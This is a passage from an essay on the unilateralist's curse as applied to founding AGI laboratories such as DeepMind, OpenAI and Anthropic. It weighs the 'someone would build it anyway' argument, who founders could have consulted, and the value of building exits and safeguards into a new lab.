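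So the curse gives at least a mild warning about nearly every AGI project, and too few of these projects have a known outcome to calculate how often the warning is wrong. Suppose that one in three such foundings is harmful, and that the rules warn against 90% of the harmful ones and 70% of the others. After a warning, the chance that a founding is harmful rises only from 33% to 39%. That increase is too small to settle whether to found a laboratory, but it can justify spending a few months consulting others or adding a clause to a contract.

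The choice of cases also biases the test. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they succeeded, and testing any rule only on projects that turned out to matter makes it look better.

### "Somebody would have built it anyway"

Founders and investors often answer a warning by saying that AGI was coming with or without them. Much of the evidence supports this. In 2012 a Toronto team that included Sutskever won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google Brain already existed, and Facebook and Baidu soon set up laboratories. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT and its competitors. These companies could see the commercial value of AI without fearing it.

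On the other side, each new laboratory was partly a response to an earlier one. Tom's Hardware says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding, and the emails support this. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and by September 2026 the two companies were, according to PBS, "locked in steep competition". Large companies did not always move quickly on their own. *What just happened?* reports that DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, joined DeepMind from OpenAI and urged his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on DeepMind's first large language model.

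The same essay points out that the "someone else" in these arguments was usually another researcher who said he was working on safety, and who also believed that someone else would go ahead. For example, suppose a purely commercial company has a 30% chance of building some risky system within a few years, and each of three safety-minded groups has a 60% chance. Each group can truthfully say that if it alone abstains, there is still an 89% chance that somebody will build the system. But if all three abstain, the chance falls to 30%, so the excuse doesn't hold for the three together.

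Risks can build up in the same way. A founder who thinks existing laboratories create a 10% chance of disaster may accept another two percentage points for the sake of having a careful competitor. If five founders in turn do this, the total reaches 20%, even though each thought the risk they added was small.

Tallinn acted on the argument as an investor. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*). He put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He now says that the plan failed, and that companies whose leaders were privately worried still avoided steps that would have dealt with the danger.

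The reply weakens a warning to stop. If a rival is almost certain to arrive within a year, a founder who abstains delays AI by at most a year and gives up any influence over what the rival does. But a year may be valuable. Amodei has said one or two extra years before the most dangerous models could greatly reduce the risk. Guesses about how much OpenAI alone sped up AI range from under a year to several years, and rest on little more than judgement. Even the low end is comparable to the delay Amodei now wants.

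A founder who gives this reply still has to believe that his choice made the world safer, since otherwise there was no point in founding the laboratory. But if his choice made a difference, it may have made the world less safe.

### Whom to ask, and what asking costs

No institution had the authority to approve an AGI laboratory, in 2010 or later. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, but no such laws or customs existed for AGI. A national regulator would have solved only part of the problem, because the most permissive country could still have decided for everyone.

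The founders did have people to ask, though. DeepMind's founders could have approached the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute in Oxford. By 2015 Altman could also have asked several newer organizations. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2013, and those of the Future of Life Institute and AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, to 2014. None of these organizations could have forbidden another laboratory, but they could have said whether they thought it was wise.

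A few conversations would not have reliably shown what most experts thought. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might think. Suppose 60% of experts oppose a plan. A majority of five experts chosen at random would still favour it 32% of the time, and a majority of 17 would favour it 20% of the time. A founder who stops asking once he has enough encouragement will be misled much more often. The main benefit of asking is that even one person may raise an objection the founder hadn't considered.

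Asking others first can do harm. At the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's founders described their work to Musk while he was preparing to compete with them. News of OpenAI led DeepMind to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits. Someone who hears a good plan may copy it. Legg also feared that raising the alarm could start a secret arms race.

Another danger is asking the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues observed in 2013 that their principle could help groups that are already powerful, such as mafia bosses who learn to cooperate better. If established laboratories could vote on new ones, they would have a strong incentive to call a competitor reckless. Google might have kept its lead by appealing to caution, and Altman would have been right to object.

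Founders can avoid many of these drawbacks by asking someone who has neither the wish nor the means to compete. One such person might be enough. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting only the tallest party decide would remove the curse, because the most optimistic person would no longer decide for everybody. In the earlier example with five parties, the chance of the bad act falls from 58% to 16%. Nobody would adopt that rule, but potential founders could all defer to the same respected outsider. If each picked their own adviser, the most optimistic adviser would decide.

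A founder can also ask about the principle before revealing the plan. Altman's letter on regulation would have been a good opportunity to do so, but he wanted to release it with a message that began "now that we are doing this" (email reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

### Stopping, or leaving a way out

Much weaker evidence can justify warning founders to build in exits than warning them to stop, because they would only be making it easier to stop later, not giving up the whole project on uncertain evidence.

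In the earlier example, the founders see a 40% chance that the laboratory will turn out badly. The loss in that case is 10 if they can never close it, but only 2 if they can close it in time, so the exit is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. An optimist who sees only a 10% chance of the bad case should still give up as much as 0.8 for the exit, a tenth of what he expects the whole project to be worth. The founders' confidence makes them likely to ignore a warning to stop, but it is a much weaker reason not to plan an exit.

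The claim that others would build AGI anyway is also weaker here. A likely rival is a reason to found the laboratory sooner, but not to make it impossible to close. An exit is worth less if the rival would do the same harm after the laboratory shut, but the founders might still want to leave Google or stop selling to an army, as DeepMind's staff came to want.

Exits can also fail. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. The founders of both companies had foreseen the need for a safeguard, but they either kept the power to change it or left that power with people who depended on the staff. A safeguard is more likely to survive if outsiders must consent to its removal and employees cannot defeat it by resigning.

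Such terms are easiest to get before anyone has a reason to oppose them. DeepMind's founders had their best chance to get them in January 2014, while three bidders were competing. OpenAI's founders had theirs before the first investors arrived in March 2019, and Anthropic's founders had theirs before the company took outside money in 2021.
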